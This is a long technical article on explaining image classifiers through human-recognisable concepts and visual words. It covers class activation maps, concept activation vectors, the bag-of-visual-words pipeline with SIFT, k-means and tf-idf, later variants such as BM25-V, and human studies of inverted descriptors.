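# Explaining image models through visual words and human-understandable concepts

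## What does it mean to explain an image model through concepts?

Concept-based explanation methods describe what an image model computes in terms of visual properties that people recognise, such as stripes, wheels or the colour red. An image model converts a picture into long lists of numbers and derives its answer from them. People can print these numbers out but cannot tell what they mean, so concept methods replace them with a shorter description in which each entry stands for something visible.

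Explaining image models through concepts is an older idea than deep learning. Computer vision systems of the 2000s described a picture by its visual words, which are clusters of similar-looking image regions. This vocabulary comes from the data, as Foncubierta-Rodríguez, Müller and Depeursinge (2017) note in *From visual words to a visual grammar*, so it includes only concepts found there. Deep networks later became more accurate than these systems. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classic methods reached about 50% accuracy and a leading network of 2020 reached 88.4%, according to Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Unlike the earlier systems, however, the networks had no ready-made vocabulary for their internal descriptions.

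### From a photograph to a class score

An image classifier is a model that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. A standard example is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They trained it on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, one of which is "zebra".

Suppose the network receives a photograph of a zebra standing in grass. The input is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Each stage of the network turns its input into a coarser grid with more numbers at each position. The first layer produces a 112 by 112 grid with 64 numbers at each position, and the last convolutional layer produces a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048. The 2,048 numbers at one position form an activation vector for one patch of the image. One vector corresponds roughly to the zebra's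 flank and another to the grass at its feet, but each also depends on pixels outside its own grid cell.

Next the network averages the 49 patch vectors, coordinate by coordinate, into a single pooled vector *h* for the whole image. A final linear layer holds 2,048 weights for every class and computes a weighted sum:

zebra score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈h₂₀₄₈ + b

where *b* is a constant. This raw class score is a logit. A function called softmax turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities, and the class with the largest logit becomes the answer. From the pooled vector onwards, then, the computation is school arithmetic. What is missing is any account of what h₇₃₁ = 0.4 has to do with zebras.

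### Units and directions

A unit is one coordinate of an activation vector, such as the 731st. A unit does not have to correspond to a single concept, though it would be easiest to interpret if it did. For example, if a unit took large values for stripes and stayed at zero for everything else, a person could label it "stripes" and use its value to tell whether stripes are present.

In an imaginary layer with only two units, A and B, a striped patch produces activations of 3 on A and 3 on B, a wheel produces 4 and 0, and grass produces 0 and 4. The stripes fall between the wheel and the grass on both units, so no threshold on either unit picks out the stripes alone. Adding the two activations and dividing by √2 measures each patch along the diagonal. The stripes then score 4.2 and the other two patches 2.8 each, so a threshold of 3.5 separates them. The diagonal is an example of a direction,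 which is a fixed set of weights for adding up the units' activations. A single unit is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on the rest.

The final layer of a real classifier already represents each class as a direction. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, rewrite each logit, apart from its constant, as the projection of the activation vector onto a class direction, multiplied by the length of that class's weight vector. "Zebra" is therefore a direction in the space of pooled vectors that generally mixes many units. Concepts that nobody trained the network to name may have directions too. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, cite several earlier experiments in which simple linear classifiers could find linear combinations of units that carried meaningful information.

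### The networks and their training

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. Each of its layers slides small filters across the image and applies the same filter at every position, so a filter that detects stripes works anywhere in the image. Information travels between neighbours first and reaches distant parts of the image only after many layers. A vision transformer has much less of this structure built in. In the design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) presented in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, the model cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, turns each into a vector with a learned linear map, and adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. In each layer, self-attention lets every patch vector take in information from every other, however far apart they are. An extra vector that belongs to no patch, the class token, gathers information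 from all of them, and its final state represents the whole image. When trained only on ImageNet, these transformers scored a few percentage points below comparable ResNets, but they matched or beat the ResNets after training on collections of 14 to 300 million images.

Both kinds of network can learn without a fixed list of classes. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which map images and texts to vectors in one shared space. For each batch of N pairs, training increases the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) of the N true pairs and decreases it for the N² − N false ones. After training, the text encoder can turn class names into vectors, which serve as the weights of a final linear layer. A classifier built this way matched the original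 ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million examples ResNet-50 was trained on. This is useful for concept explanations because a word can now supply a direction, without the need to collect example images.

Meta's DINOv2 uses no text. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained it on 142 million images with two copies of a vision transformer, a student and a teacher. The teacher is a running average of the student's past versions. The two receive different crops of the same picture, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output, including what the teacher computes for patches hidden from the student. Oquab and colleagues then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the patch vectors of related images vary most, and coloured each patch by its position along the first three. The same parts came out in the same colour across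 images, even when the pose, drawing style or object differed, although the model was trained without part labels.

The successor, *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), has 7 billion parameters. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues found that patch vectors deteriorated during long training runs of models above roughly 300 million parameters, so they added a training phase to repair them. DINOv3 performs about as well as CLIP's descendants on tasks that concern the whole image and clearly better on tasks that need a good vector for every patch. That difference matters because many concept methods use patch vectors as input.

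### What a heatmap leaves out

The most familiar explanation of an image classifier is a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the pixels that counted most towards the answer. Class activation maps, from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, make it easy to see what such a picture contains. Since the network averages over positions and then takes a weighted sum over units, the order of the two steps makes no difference. Apart from a constant, the zebra logit splits exactly into one contribution per position:

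M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y)

Here fₖ(x, y) is the activation of unit *k* at position (x, y), and wₖ is that unit's weight for "zebra". The heatmap is M enlarged to the size of the photograph, and it locates objects well. Zhou and colleagues drew boxes around the hot regions, and a network trained without boxes failed to locate the object in 37.1% of test images, with five guesses allowed. AlexNet, an earlier network fully trained on boxes, failed in 34.2%.

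The sum over *k* discards information about which units contributed at each position. Suppose one position has a unit for stripes with activation 3 and weight 2, and another has a unit for grass with activation 1 and weight 6. Both positions contribute 6 and receive the same colour. The map therefore can't show whether the model recognised a zebra by its stripes or by the grass, unless the two lie in different places. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem as knowing where the model looks but not what it sees. Its example is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 classified as "shovel". A heatmap marks the influential region but doesn't explain the mistake. The CRAFT method breaks activation vectors into concepts, and it attributed the answer mainly to two, labelled "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in photographs of the class "shovel", and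 ski pants are typical of people shovelling snow. Fel and colleagues chose these names by interpreting groups of similar image crops, but the names give an investigator something to check.

Heatmaps can mislead people even about location. Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to estimate whether each network relied on the image or the caption. When they showed heatmaps to 50 people and asked how important the image and the caption had been, participants got the right answer 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Participants were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The study covered only two heatmap methods, but the caption and the object occupied different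 parts of the picture, so a heatmap ought to be able to show which one the network relied on.

### A map between two spaces

Kim and colleagues also defined interpretation in general terms. In their account, a model's state is a point in a vector space E_m, whose axes are things like pixel values and unit activations, while people work in another space, E_h, whose axes are concepts. An interpretation is a function *g* from E_m to E_h. For the zebra photograph, *g* would take the 2,048 pooled numbers and return something like "stripes: high, grass: moderate, wheel: none".

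When *g* is linear, each concept score is a weighted sum of activations, which measures them along a direction. This is why much of the field's work is searching for directions. Kim and colleagues find a direction by separating the activations of images that show a concept from those of random images, and call it a concept activation vector. They do not expect *g* to be complete, since it may leave parts of the model's state unexplained and cannot cover every concept a person might have. No one has a list of the axes of E_h either, so every method has to settle on a set of concepts before it can return anything.

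### Interpretability and fidelity

An explanation needs both interpretability, which is how well people understand it, and fidelity, often called faithfulness in the literature, which is how closely it matches what the model computes. Kumar and Ahuja treat these as separate properties that trade off, because simplifying an explanation for a reader leaves out some of the computation. Interpretability should be tested through studies with people, and fidelity by comparing the explanation with the model, for instance by trying to recompute the model's output from the explanation alone.

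Kumar and Ahuja observe that the most faithful explanation of a model is the model itself. But someone given the 2,048 weights of the zebra class and the pooled vector of the photograph could compute the logit exactly without understanding why the model produced it.

Guided Backpropagation has the opposite problem, since its maps are easy to read but don't reflect what the network has learned. This heatmap method traces a class score back to the pixels, discarding negative contributions, and its maps show crisp outlines of the animal. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested it by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. The maps did not change, even after the network had lost everything it had learned. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no network,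 so a viewer who found such a map convincing would have been responding to the outlines in the photograph. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM, a relative of class activation maps, did change when the weights did. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, and a map can meet it while still misidentifying which pixels mattered. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) adds that the methods that pass tend to produce noisy maps, which are harder to read.

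The problem also applies to concepts. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a network encodes a concept from whether it uses the concept in its prediction. If a linear classifier can tell striped from unstriped images by their activation vectors, the network encodes stripes. Whether stripes influence the zebra logit depends on how that logit changes when the vector moves in the stripe direction. The classifier's success doesn't establish that stripes led to the answer "zebra", though someone who reads "stripes: high" beside that answer will naturally assume they did.

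### The choices that distinguish the methods

Methods differ in where the vocabulary comes from, how its entries get their names, and whether the model itself changes.

| Method | Source of the vocabulary | Source of the names | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual words | Learned by clustering image regions | People look at examples afterwards | A classifier built on word counts |
| Labels for units | The network's own units | Labelled images | Left alone |
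| Concept activation vectors | A person's choice | The example images that person collects | Left alone |
| Clustering or decomposing activation vectors | Learned from the activations | People look at examples afterwards | Left alone |
| Concept bottleneck models | Usually fixed before training | Labels or a list of words | Built around the concepts |

Fixing the vocabulary beforehand guarantees that every concept has a meaning. But according to Kumar and Ahuja, labelled concept images are costly and subjective, and a fixed list may omit properties the model relies on. If nobody listed "ski pants", for example, testing can't show whether the model uses them. Discovered concepts avoid that restriction, but someone must then work out what each one is, and some can't be named. Fel and colleagues warn that this step invites confirmation bias, because the concepts that make sense to a person need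 not be the ones the model uses to classify. CLIP makes the distinction between fixed and discovered concepts somewhat less sharp, since it can attach words to images without a labelled example of each concept.

Most concept methods are post-hoc, meaning they explain a finished model without changing it. Others build the explanation into the model. *Show and Tell* (2025) sorts the field by this distinction and by whether explanations use heatmaps or concepts, and it proposes a model with a built-in explanation that also locates its concepts in the image. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions, so the explanation is a step in the computation and needs no separate formula to connect it to the output. A user who notices that the model has missed the stripes can correct that score and get a new answer. However, rebuilding an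 already accurate network takes a lot of resources, as Kim and colleagues point out, and models with built-in explanations often perform worse than unrestricted ones.

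## How does a visual vocabulary turn an image into a histogram?

A visual vocabulary is a fixed list of types of image region. To turn an image into a histogram, a program sorts the image's regions into these types and counts how many fall into each. The idea comes from text search, where a program can represent a document by how often each dictionary word occurs in it, ignoring word order. Images have no ready-made words to count. A program can describe a small region by a vector of numbers, but two regions almost never produce the same vector, so someone first has to divide the possible vectors into a limited number of types.

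Texture researchers took this step first. According to Grauman and Leibe's *Visual Recognition*, Leung and Malik clustered the responses of image filters in 1999 and described materials by histograms of the resulting "textons". *Video Google* (Sivic and Zisserman, 2003) used the same idea to search films, and *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints* (Csurka, Dance and colleagues, 2004) used it to classify photographs. Both systems choose regions, compute a local descriptor for each, and cluster the descriptors of a training collection into visual words. They then assign every region of a new image to its nearest word and count how often each word occurs.

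### Choosing regions and describing them

Interest point detectors locate places in an image, such as corners and high-contrast blobs, that a program can find again after the camera moves. Sivic and Zisserman used one detector for corners and another for blobs, and typically obtained about 1,600 regions from a 720 by 576 pixel film frame. Each region is an ellipse whose shape adapts to the viewpoint, so it covers roughly the same piece of a wall whether the camera is in front of the wall or off to one side.

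The alternative is to take regions from a regular grid, whatever they contain. Grauman and Leibe recommend interest points for recognising one particular object, such as a landmark, and grids for recognising categories. Interest points suit a landmark because two photographs of the same tower share many corners. Two different bicycles may not, and the points that are easiest to find again are not necessarily the ones that distinguish bicycles from other objects. Interest points also leave out plain surfaces. *Introduction to the Bag of Features Paradigm for Image Classification and Retrieval* (O'Hara and Draper, 2011) discusses two frames of a concrete street that Sivic and Zisserman's system failed to match well. The detectors had left about half of each frame unsampled, although large areas of blank concrete are a good clue to the location.

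The usual local descriptor in these systems is SIFT, a set of histograms of edge directions developed by David Lowe. At each pixel of a region, the program computes the gradient, which is the direction in which brightness increases fastest and how steeply it increases. It then divides the region into a 4 by 4 grid of cells and adds up the gradient strengths in eight direction bins per cell, which gives 16 × 8 = 128 numbers. On a patch of vertical zebra stripes, brightness changes only horizontally, so nearly all the gradient strength falls into the left and right bins.

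SIFT tolerates small changes in lighting and position. Brightening every pixel by the same amount leaves the gradients unchanged, and scaling the vector to a fixed length cancels a change in contrast. If the region moves by a few pixels, most edges stay in the same cell. However, both early systems discarded colour before computing SIFT, so none of their visual words could represent "red".

### Clustering descriptors into words

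Both systems build the vocabulary with k-means, an algorithm that divides a set of vectors into *k* clusters. It looks for *k* centres that make the total squared distance between the descriptors and their nearest centres as small as possible:

J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − m₍c(i)₎‖²

Here xᵢ is a descriptor, c(i) is the cluster it belongs to, and m₍c(i)₎ is the centre of that cluster. The algorithm starts from arbitrary centres, then alternates between assigning each descriptor to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of the descriptors assigned to it.

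Suppose the descriptors are the single numbers 1, 2, 8 and 9, and the two centres start at 1 and 2. The first assignment puts 1 in one cluster and 2, 8 and 9 in the other, so the centres move to 1 and 6.33. Now 2 is closer to the first centre and changes cluster. The centres move to 1.5 and 8.5, and nothing changes after that. Neither step can increase J, so the procedure always stops, but it can stop at a poor solution, depending on the starting centres. Both teams therefore ran it several times.

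K-means does not determine the number of words. Sivic and Zisserman chose the number that gave the best search results. Csurka and colleagues tried different sizes and starting points and kept the vocabulary that classified images best, explaining that they were not interested in a "correct" clustering. They also warned that their words need not have a repeatable meaning such as "eyes" or "car wheels". J does not measure whether people can recognise the clusters, so that has to be tested by experiment.

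Once the vocabulary exists, the program can discard the training descriptors and keep only the centres. It compares each region of a new image with the centres and adds one to the nearest centre's count in the histogram. Most counts remain at zero. In O'Hara and Draper's example, an image has 5,000 regions and the vocabulary has 100,000 words, so at least 95% of the counts are zero. Finding the nearest centre is slow when the vocabulary is very large, so some systems arrange the words in a tree by repeatedly splitting each cluster into smaller ones. The number of comparisons then grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which makes a vocabulary of a million words practical.

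### Searching a film by its visual words

Sivic and Zisserman wanted to find every appearance of an object in a film after a user had outlined it in one frame. They clustered about 200,000 descriptors from *Run Lola Run* into roughly 6,000 words for corner-like regions and 10,000 for blobs. They then borrowed a weighting from text search called term frequency–inverse document frequency, or tf-idf. The weight of word *i* in image *d* is

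tᵢ = (nᵢd / n_d) × log(N / Nᵢ)

where nᵢd is the number of times the word occurs in the image, n_d is the number of words in the image, N is the number of images in the collection and Nᵢ is the number of images that contain the word. The first factor is large for words that make up much of the image, and the second for words that are rare in the collection. This is the definition in their 2009 article. The 2003 paper counts all occurrences of the word in the second factor instead of the images containing it.

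For example, suppose a collection has eight images and a vocabulary of four words. A real system would only number the words, but names make the example easier to follow. One image shows a zebra in grass and another shows a jeep in grass, and each has ten regions. Logarithms are to base 2.

| Word | Images containing it | log(N / Nᵢ) | Zebra count | Jeep count | Zebra weight | Jeep weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
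| Stripes | 2 of 8 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Grass | 4 of 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Plain corner | 8 of 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel rim | 2 of 8 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |

The system compares images by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For the raw counts, the products add up to 2 × 2 + 4 × 4 = 20 and each vector has length 6, so the similarity is 20/36, or 0.56. Most of it comes from plain corners, which occur in every image in the collection. With the tf-idf weights, the products add up to 0.04 and each vector has a squared length of 0.68, so the similarity drops to 0.04/0.68, or 0.06, all of which comes from the grass.

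To avoid comparing a query with every image in full, the system keeps an inverted file, which works like the index of a book. The file lists the frames that contain each word, so a search only needs to look up the words inside the outlined region. The system also ignores the most common words, as text search engines ignore "the". Finally, it checks the layout of the matches, counting a matched region in favour of a frame only if other matches lie near it in both the query and the frame.

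The first test used 164 frames from 19 locations in *Run Lola Run*, and the system ranked the frames perfectly for 17 of the locations. In 2009, Sivic and Zisserman's *Efficient visual search of videos cast as text retrieval* tested searches for six objects, including clocks and a microphone, in 5,640 frames sampled from *Groundhog Day*. It measured average precision, which is 1 when every correct shot comes before every wrong one. Tf-idf alone scored 0.58. Comparing the descriptors without a vocabulary scored 0.56 and took about 500 seconds per search, so replacing descriptors with words did not reduce accuracy on this small test. Adding the layout check raised the score to 0.72, and the full search took 0.82 seconds.

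Search accuracy depended on which film the vocabulary was learned from. When Sivic and Zisserman searched *Groundhog Day* with 16,000 words learned from *Casablanca*, average precision was 0.31, compared with 0.71 for the same number of words learned from *Groundhog Day*. Combining the two vocabularies gave 0.69. The number of words also matters. Unrelated regions match if there are too few, while too many words can split slightly different views of the same region into different clusters, so the system misses the match.

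### Classifying with a histogram

Csurka and colleagues used a much smaller vocabulary of 1,000 words, because a classifier can learn what cars have in common only if different cars share words. Their collection had 1,776 photographs of faces, buildings, trees, cars, phones, bikes and books. A Naive Bayes classifier, which treats the words in an image as independent, misclassified 28% of the photographs. A linear support vector machine, which separates each class from the others using a weighted sum of the word counts, reduced the error to 15%.

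That figure is somewhat inflated because 792 of the photographs were faces, and the support vector machine recognised 98% of them. Its average accuracy over the seven classes was 78%, compared with 70% for Naive Bayes. It recognised only 55% of the phones, fewer than Naive Bayes did, and labelled another 34% as faces. Csurka and colleagues attribute the confusion with faces to the large number of faces in the training set.

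A linear classifier computes a class score from the histogram as a weighted sum plus a constant *b*, just as ResNet-50's final layer computes a logit from the pooled vector, but the numbers it weights are counts of visual words. If word *j* occurs hⱼ times and has weight wⱼ for the class, it contributes wⱼhⱼ to the score. Suppose a zebra classifier has weights of 0.5 for stripes, 0.2 for grass, 0 for plain corners and −0.6 for wheel rims, with b = −1. The zebra image above gets 2.0 from stripes and 0.4 from grass, so its score is 1.4 after adding *b*. The jeep image gets 0.4 from grass and −2.4 from wheel rims, so its score is −3.0. A reader can see from the weights that the classifier uses grass as weak evidence for zebras.

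The score also splits exactly among the regions, since each striped region adds 0.5. An explanation can therefore give both the location and the type of the evidence, whereas a class activation map gives only the location. It needs no surrogate model, because the list of contributions is the computation. Naive Bayes allows the same split once logarithms turn its product of probabilities into a sum. A quadratic or cubic classifier does not allow this split, because it multiplies the counts of different words together. Csurka and colleagues compared linear, quadratic and cubic classifiers and found that the linear one performed best on every class except cars.

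### What the histogram loses, and the repairs

A histogram does not record where in the image each word occurred. If the regions do not overlap, shuffling them leaves the histogram unchanged. This makes the method tolerant of changes in pose and viewpoint, but a classifier that sees only the histogram can't learn that wheels belong under a car. Counting over the whole image also mixes words from the object with words from its background, so grass can count as evidence for "zebra".

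*Beyond Bags of Features* (Lazebnik, Schmid and Ponce, 2006) restored some of the layout with a spatial pyramid, which joins one histogram for the whole image, one for each quarter and one for each cell of a 4 by 4 grid, 21 in all. On photographs of 15 kinds of scene, such as kitchens, forests and streets, the pyramid raised accuracy with 200 words from 72.2% to 81.1%. Adding this rough position information helped more than doubling the vocabulary, which raised accuracy only to 74.8% without the pyramid. An 8 by 8 grid on its own performed worse than the 4 by 4 grid on its own, because too few regions matched in each cell.

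The pyramid's entries are about as easy to read as those of a plain histogram. For instance, an entry may count the striped regions in the upper left quarter rather than in the whole image. The classifier is no longer linear in the counts, because it compares two images by adding up the smaller of their two counts in each entry. But the sum treats entries separately, so each one still has an exact contribution to the score.

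Assigning every region to a single word also discards the differences within a cluster. In 2008, Philbin, Chum and colleagues, in *Lost in Quantization*, pointed out that two descriptors in the same cluster count as identical, while two on either side of a boundary count as entirely different, however close they are. Their remedy is soft assignment, which divides each region among its nearest words in proportion to

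exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where *d* is the distance to the word's centre and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If σ = 1 and the two nearest centres are at distances of 1 and 1.2, the region counts as 0.55 of one word and 0.45 of the other. Philbin and colleagues found that this always improved retrieval with large vocabularies, at the cost of a larger index, and that it helped most when the vocabulary came from a different set of images. Entries become slightly harder to read, because a value of 2 can mean two typical examples of a word or several regions that only partly resemble it.

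Two other repairs record how descriptors differ from the centre of their cluster. VLAD (vector of locally aggregated descriptors) subtracts the centre from each descriptor in a cluster and adds up the differences. Fisher vectors use a probabilistic vocabulary, in which each word has a spread as well as a centre, and record how the descriptors differ from both. The table below compares the methods for a vocabulary of 200 words and descriptors of 128 numbers.

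| Representation | Entries | What one entry records |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 200 | How many regions are nearest to a word |
| Soft assignment | 200 | The sum of the regions' partial memberships in a word |
| Spatial pyramid | 4,200 | How often a word occurs in one part of the image |
| VLAD | 25,600 | The summed difference from a word's centre in one descriptor coordinate |
| Fisher vector | 51,200 | The departure from a word's centre or spread in one descriptor coordinate |

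VLAD and Fisher vectors are much harder to interpret than histograms. A VLAD entry might mean that the regions near word 57 had stronger gradients than usual in one direction in one corner cell. The entries don't even show whether the word is present, since two regions that differ from the word's centre in opposite ways cancel out and leave zeros. With a linear classifier, one can still add up a word's 128 contributions to get an exact total. But for a word that represents stripes, that total reflects how the image's stripes differ from average stripes, which is difficult to show to anyone.

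### Visual words from a neural network

The method does not require SIFT, since k-means can also cluster a network's patch vectors. Some researchers later used this clustering to explain classifiers. *AnyLoc* (2023), a system for recognising places, uses DINOv2 for its local descriptors and VLAD to combine them, with a separate vocabulary for each kind of environment. *REDI* (2026) lists several recent uses of tf-idf on learned features, including finding the channels of a convolutional network that are characteristic of one class.

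BM25-V, presented in *Visual Words Meet BM25* (Han, Park and Seo, March 2026), is the closest return to *Video Google*. It starts from SigLIP2, an image and text model from Google that produces 729 patch vectors for each image. Instead of k-means, it uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each of the autoencoder's 18,432 latents, one per direction, serves as a visual word. A patch activates 16 of them to different degrees, which is closer to soft assignment than to counting nearest centres. The system adds up each word's activations over all the patches and keeps the 16 largest totals for the image.

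BM25, a standard scoring formula in text search, then compares the query with each stored image:

score = Σᵢ IDFᵢ × 2.5fᵢ / (fᵢ + 1.5(0.25 + 0.75L))

The sum runs over the words in the query, so each shared word has an exact contribution to the match. IDFᵢ is large for rare words, fᵢ is the total activation of word *i* in the stored image, and L is the sum of that image's activations divided by the average for the collection. In an image with L = 1, the fraction is 1 when fᵢ = 1, about 1.67 when fᵢ = 3, and never more than 2.5, so a large area of grass can't outweigh all the other words.

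Han and colleagues trained the autoencoder on ImageNet and tested it without further training on seven collections of birds, cars, aircraft, pets, flowers, textures and food. On average, the first image returned belonged to the right class in 72% of searches, compared with 86% when they compared SigLIP2's pooled image vectors directly. The gap was widest for the 200 bird species (47% against 77%) and almost disappeared for textures (75% against 76%).

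They therefore propose BM25-V as a first stage that selects 200 candidates, which the pooled vectors then rank. This combination also reached 86%. In at least 99.3% of searches, the 200 candidates included an image of the right class, but that is easy when there are few classes. With 37 equally common pet breeds, 200 images picked at random would include the right breed more than 99% of the time. The visual words account exactly for which images became candidates, but they don't explain the final order, which comes from the pooled vectors.

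Han and colleagues justify the BM25 formula by noting that, as in text, a few words occur almost everywhere and most are rare. Fewer than 2% of the words in use appeared in more than half of a collection's images. However, replacing BM25 with a plain sum of products changed accuracy by two percentage points or less on most of the collections, because keeping only the 16 strongest words had already removed much of what the weighting was meant to suppress. Sparsity mattered far more than the weighting. In a test on the birds with a smaller dictionary, raising the number of active words per patch from 16 to 128 reduced first-place accuracy from 51% to 4%.

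A learned word also depends on more of the image than a SIFT word does. A SIFT descriptor depends only on the pixels in and immediately around its region, while a transformer's patch vector contains information from the whole image. When BM25-V counts a word at one patch, the evidence for that word may therefore be elsewhere in the image.

### A vocabulary for every page

All of these systems use one vocabulary for the whole collection. *Bag of Bags* (Gogawale, Grudka and colleagues, April 2026) gives each image its own. It aims to find fragments that came from the same manuscript in the Cairo Genizah, a store of medieval manuscripts whose fragments are now scattered among dozens of libraries. A shared vocabulary suits this task badly because it can put two scribes' versions of the same letter in one cluster, which hides the difference a scholar needs as evidence.

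One program cuts out the connected ink shapes on a page, which are mostly letters, and a small autoencoder turns each into 128 numbers. K-means then finds 20 typical shapes for that page alone, which serve as its visual words. Word 7 on one page is unrelated to word 7 on another, so the program can't compare two histograms entry by entry. Instead, it finds the distance from each typical shape to the most similar one on the other page and averages these distances in both directions. Shapes don't have to pair up one to one, which helps when damaged fragments share only some of their letters.

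On a benchmark of 287 images, the first fragment returned came from the right manuscript in 78.4% of searches, compared with 73.9% for the best shared vocabulary. That difference is at most 13 searches, so it needs confirming on a larger part of the Genizah's 250,000 or more fragments. Gogawale and colleagues also tested page vocabularies of different sizes, using a stricter one-to-one comparison. A vocabulary of 32 shapes worked best, which is roughly the number of distinct written characters in these texts.

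With separate vocabularies, a program can't use an inverted file or a linear classifier, because both need an entry to mean the same thing in every image. For larger collections, Gogawale and colleagues add a first stage that uses a shared vocabulary. The program uses ordinary histograms to select 30 candidates, then compares page vocabularies only for those.

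## Can people recognise and name visual words?

The term "visual word" suggests that each cluster has a meaning, as a written word does. *Semantic-enriched Visual Vocabulary Construction in a Weakly Supervised Context* (Rizoiu, Velcin and Lallich, 2015) illustrates this with photographs of bikes. Regions that show a wheel fall into one or a few clusters, so the centres of those clusters stand for "wheel", and a high count for them suggests a bike. But a cluster could instead collect every curved edge of a certain size, whether on a wheel, a plate or a hat. To find out what a visual word stands for, researchers can turn the numbers back into pictures and ask people what they see, or count which caption words tend to accompany it.

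### Turning descriptors back into pictures

Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, inverted HOG, a descriptor that records edge directions in a grid of cells, much as SIFT does. Many images share the same HOG descriptor, so the method can only look for a plausible one. From millions of image patches it learns two dictionaries with matching entries. *U* contains small pictures and *V* contains the HOG descriptors that go with them. To invert a descriptor φ, the program looks for weights α that minimise

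‖Vα − φ‖² + λ‖α‖₁

The first term measures how far the weighted entries of *V* are from the descriptor, and the second keeps most of the weights at zero. Applying the same weights to the pictures gives the reconstruction, Uα.

Part of the picture is a guess based on the training images, so a convincing detail may not be present in the descriptor. For example, HOG contains no colour, yet a version of the method trained on colour photographs often produced the right colours for grass and sky.

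Vondrick and colleagues showed online workers images reconstructed from the HOG descriptors of 2,000 objects and asked them to choose each object's category from 20 options. The workers were right 38% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The standard HOG diagram, which draws edge directions as small strokes, made the descriptors look less readable than they were: with it, workers were right 19% of the time and computer vision PhD students at MIT 23%.

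The pictures also showed why detectors made some mistakes. One object detector had labelled a patch of sea as a car, and the inverted descriptor of that patch did look like a car. Vondrick and colleagues then had people attempt the same task as the detector, with 25 judging each inverted patch. People matched the detector on cars, did slightly better on chairs and did slightly worse on images of people. When they saw the original photographs of the chair patches, they were almost perfect. Part of that difference comes from detail lost in the inversion rather than in HOG. A much slower program, which ran for days, recovered finer detail from the same descriptors.

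### Reassembling an image from its histogram

A histogram of visual words is harder to invert because it doesn't record where each word occurred. Kato and Harada (2015), in *Image Reconstruction from Bag-of-Visual-Words*, treated the problem as a jigsaw puzzle with 169 overlapping patches on a 13 by 13 grid. They used a million other images to count how often each word occurred at each position and how often each pair of words occurred side by side or a few steps apart. Unusual arrangements received a high penalty, and a search program swapped pieces until it found a layout with a low penalty. The program then turned each word back into an image patch with Vondrick and colleagues' method and blended the patches.

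With a vocabulary of 8,192 words, 26% of the pieces ended up in the right place and 54% of neighbouring pairs were correct, compared with under 2% for random layouts. In 87% of judgements, people chose the jigsaw picture as closest to the original over a direct inversion of the histogram and the most similar image from a large collection. However, they could see the original, so this does not show that they could have named the object without it.

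Vocabulary size mattered mainly for the layout. When Kato and Harada supplied the true positions, objects remained identifiable even with 128 words. Without them, the pictures were good with 2,048 words or more, but shapes tended to break up at 512 or fewer, and one chair disappeared.

Kato and Harada also pictured what linear classifiers had learned, by assembling an image from the histogram that each classifier scores highest. The "pizza" picture showed a circle. The "Joshua tree" picture showed a clear horizontal line, which they interpret as a sign that the classifier uses the horizon. But a classifier that receives only word counts can't have learned a line across the image. At most it gives weight to words for horizontal edges, which the jigsaw program then lines up.

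### People against the classifier

In *Seeing through bag-of-visual-word glasses*, Freytag, Rühle and colleagues (2014) tested how much people can recognise after clustering. They used photographs of 15 kinds of scene, including streets and highways, and computed HOG descriptors for overlapping 64-by-64-pixel patches. They replaced each patch with the inverted picture of its visual word. Participants saw original photographs, inverted descriptors without clustering, and versions with vocabularies of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 words. They had no time limit and could look at examples of each scene type throughout.

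A classifier that used histograms of the same features did better than the participants at every vocabulary size. The gap was largest at 32 words and narrowed as the vocabulary grew, but it remained at 2,048 words and even without clustering. People did better only on the original photographs, and only slightly. They had the advantage of seeing pictures that preserved the layout, which the classifier's histograms did not, but the classifier had learned from 100 images of each scene type, described with the same features as the test images.

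Because people did worse than on the original images even without clustering, Freytag and colleagues conclude that computing descriptors, an early step, matters most for reaching human performance on the originals. They think clusters usually correspond to blob-like shapes with little meaning, and that histograms work because they are informative statistics, not because their entries are interpretable parts. The results fit that view but don't establish it, because participants named whole scenes and never a single visual word. There were also only 20 participants, mostly colleagues from the same research group. Freytag and colleagues acknowledge this bias and had already started a larger online study.

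### Naming words by counting captions

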